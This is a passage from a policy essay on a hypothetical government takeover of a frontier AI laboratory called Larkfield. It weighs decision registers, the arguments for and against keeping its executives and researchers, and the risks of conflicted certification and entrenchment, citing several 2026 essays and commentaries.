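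Recording the reasons for each decision is the easiest safeguard to adopt. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions for every programme that deploys frontier systems, including secret ones. The government could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. For Larkfield, each entry could give the recommendation, the evidence officials checked for themselves, any objections from staff and the reason for the decision.

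Such a record would show a court or an inspector general whether the official had asked any questions of her own. It would not make her more knowledgeable, but officials who expect someone to read their reasons tend to take more care over them. The record-keeping would also need enforcing, since the inspector general's 2023 audit found that the FHFA had to improve how it retained the documents behind its conservatorship decisions.

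None of these measures would make Commerce independent of Larkfield on the hardest questions. They would work best under the separation design, where officials would rely on the executives mainly for facts about Larkfield's own laboratory, or under a statute that required prior approval for only a few important decisions, since officials who had to approve everything would soon approve most of it without reading it.

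### The policy case for keeping them

Even a lawful arrangement might be unwise. The main argument for keeping the executives is that nobody else knows how to do their work. jhallard contrasts frontier laboratories with steel mills, which follow a known recipe. In AI the recipe keeps changing, and a few researchers' unwritten knowledge can determine whether a company leads the field. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not caught up with the top American laboratories when jhallard wrote in 2026.

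The essay then presents a scenario in which the government gradually forces a laboratory to do what it wants. Employees stop working late, and a new model version demanded by the government takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, forcing reorganisations that slow everyone else. Investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

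This is a thought experiment with invented details, and it supports keeping the researchers more clearly than it supports keeping the chief executive. In the story, the first to leave are senior safety researchers who object to the work the government has ordered, and the company's own managers cannot persuade them to stay. Larkfield's executives might persuade some staff to stay through a takeover, especially those who joined because of them. They probably could not do so if the staff thought the executives were carrying out orders that betrayed the company's purpose.

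The Cairo Review gives a similar warning about China, where the government has much more power over companies. It argues that a nationalised laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers or answered mainly to bureaucrats, even if it had privileged access to state computers. This supports the case for the separation design, which leaves daily research to the people already doing it.

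Some opponents of takeovers would reject any such statute. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that every major technological revolution has produced calls for sweeping political control. Kalash thinks the public could hold a limited stake in AI companies without the government running them. On that view, the best way to keep good managers is to leave them working for a private company.

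### The policy case against keeping them

One objection to keeping the executives is that they would hold too much power. Ackerman wants to nationalise AI companies because he thinks a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction should not be "in the hands of oligarchs". A takeover that left the same people in charge and also gave them authority over their competitors would hardly satisfy him. Kalash, who is much less hostile to the companies, also reports public unease about the influence of unelected technology executives.

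*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), comes closest to a plan for the staff. They propose that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn their research arms into something like national laboratories and run their computing operations like a public utility. They value the scientists and engineers but oppose "a golden parachute for the executives or investors". Pay would follow civil service scales, and anyone dissatisfied could leave.

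That plan suits the bankruptcy they imagine better than the seizure of a thriving company. When a company has collapsed, its staff have fewer rich employers to go to. If Commerce seized Larkfield while its competitors were paying very high salaries, civil service pay could cause the departures that jhallard fears.

Divided loyalty is a more practical objection. A man named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass those tests. He said this would "cross a line that should not be crossed". Larkfield's chief scientist would face much the same conflict if she certified her own model. Even if she were honest, she might find it hard to fail a model her team had spent a year on.

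Replacing the executives would not necessarily spread power more widely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a large public-private project led by the United States, but concedes that merging private developers into it would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the President chose everyone who ran that project, he would control both the laboratory and its regulator. In *Automatic for the people?*, the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan mentions the fear that state ownership would politicise how AI companies are governed. Executives with independent standing might resist an improper order, such as a demand to cut off a president's critics, though the Secretary's power to dismiss them would make that harder.

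The risk of entrenchment, where the executives become impossible to replace, would grow over time. If only the chief scientist understood how Larkfield trained its models, the Secretary might never dare to dismiss her, despite having full legal power to do so. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the Secretary to decide every two years whether to keep each executive. It could also require Larkfield to document its training methods and prepare at least one deputy for every senior post, and have Commerce's engineers occasionally test whether the deputies could do the job.
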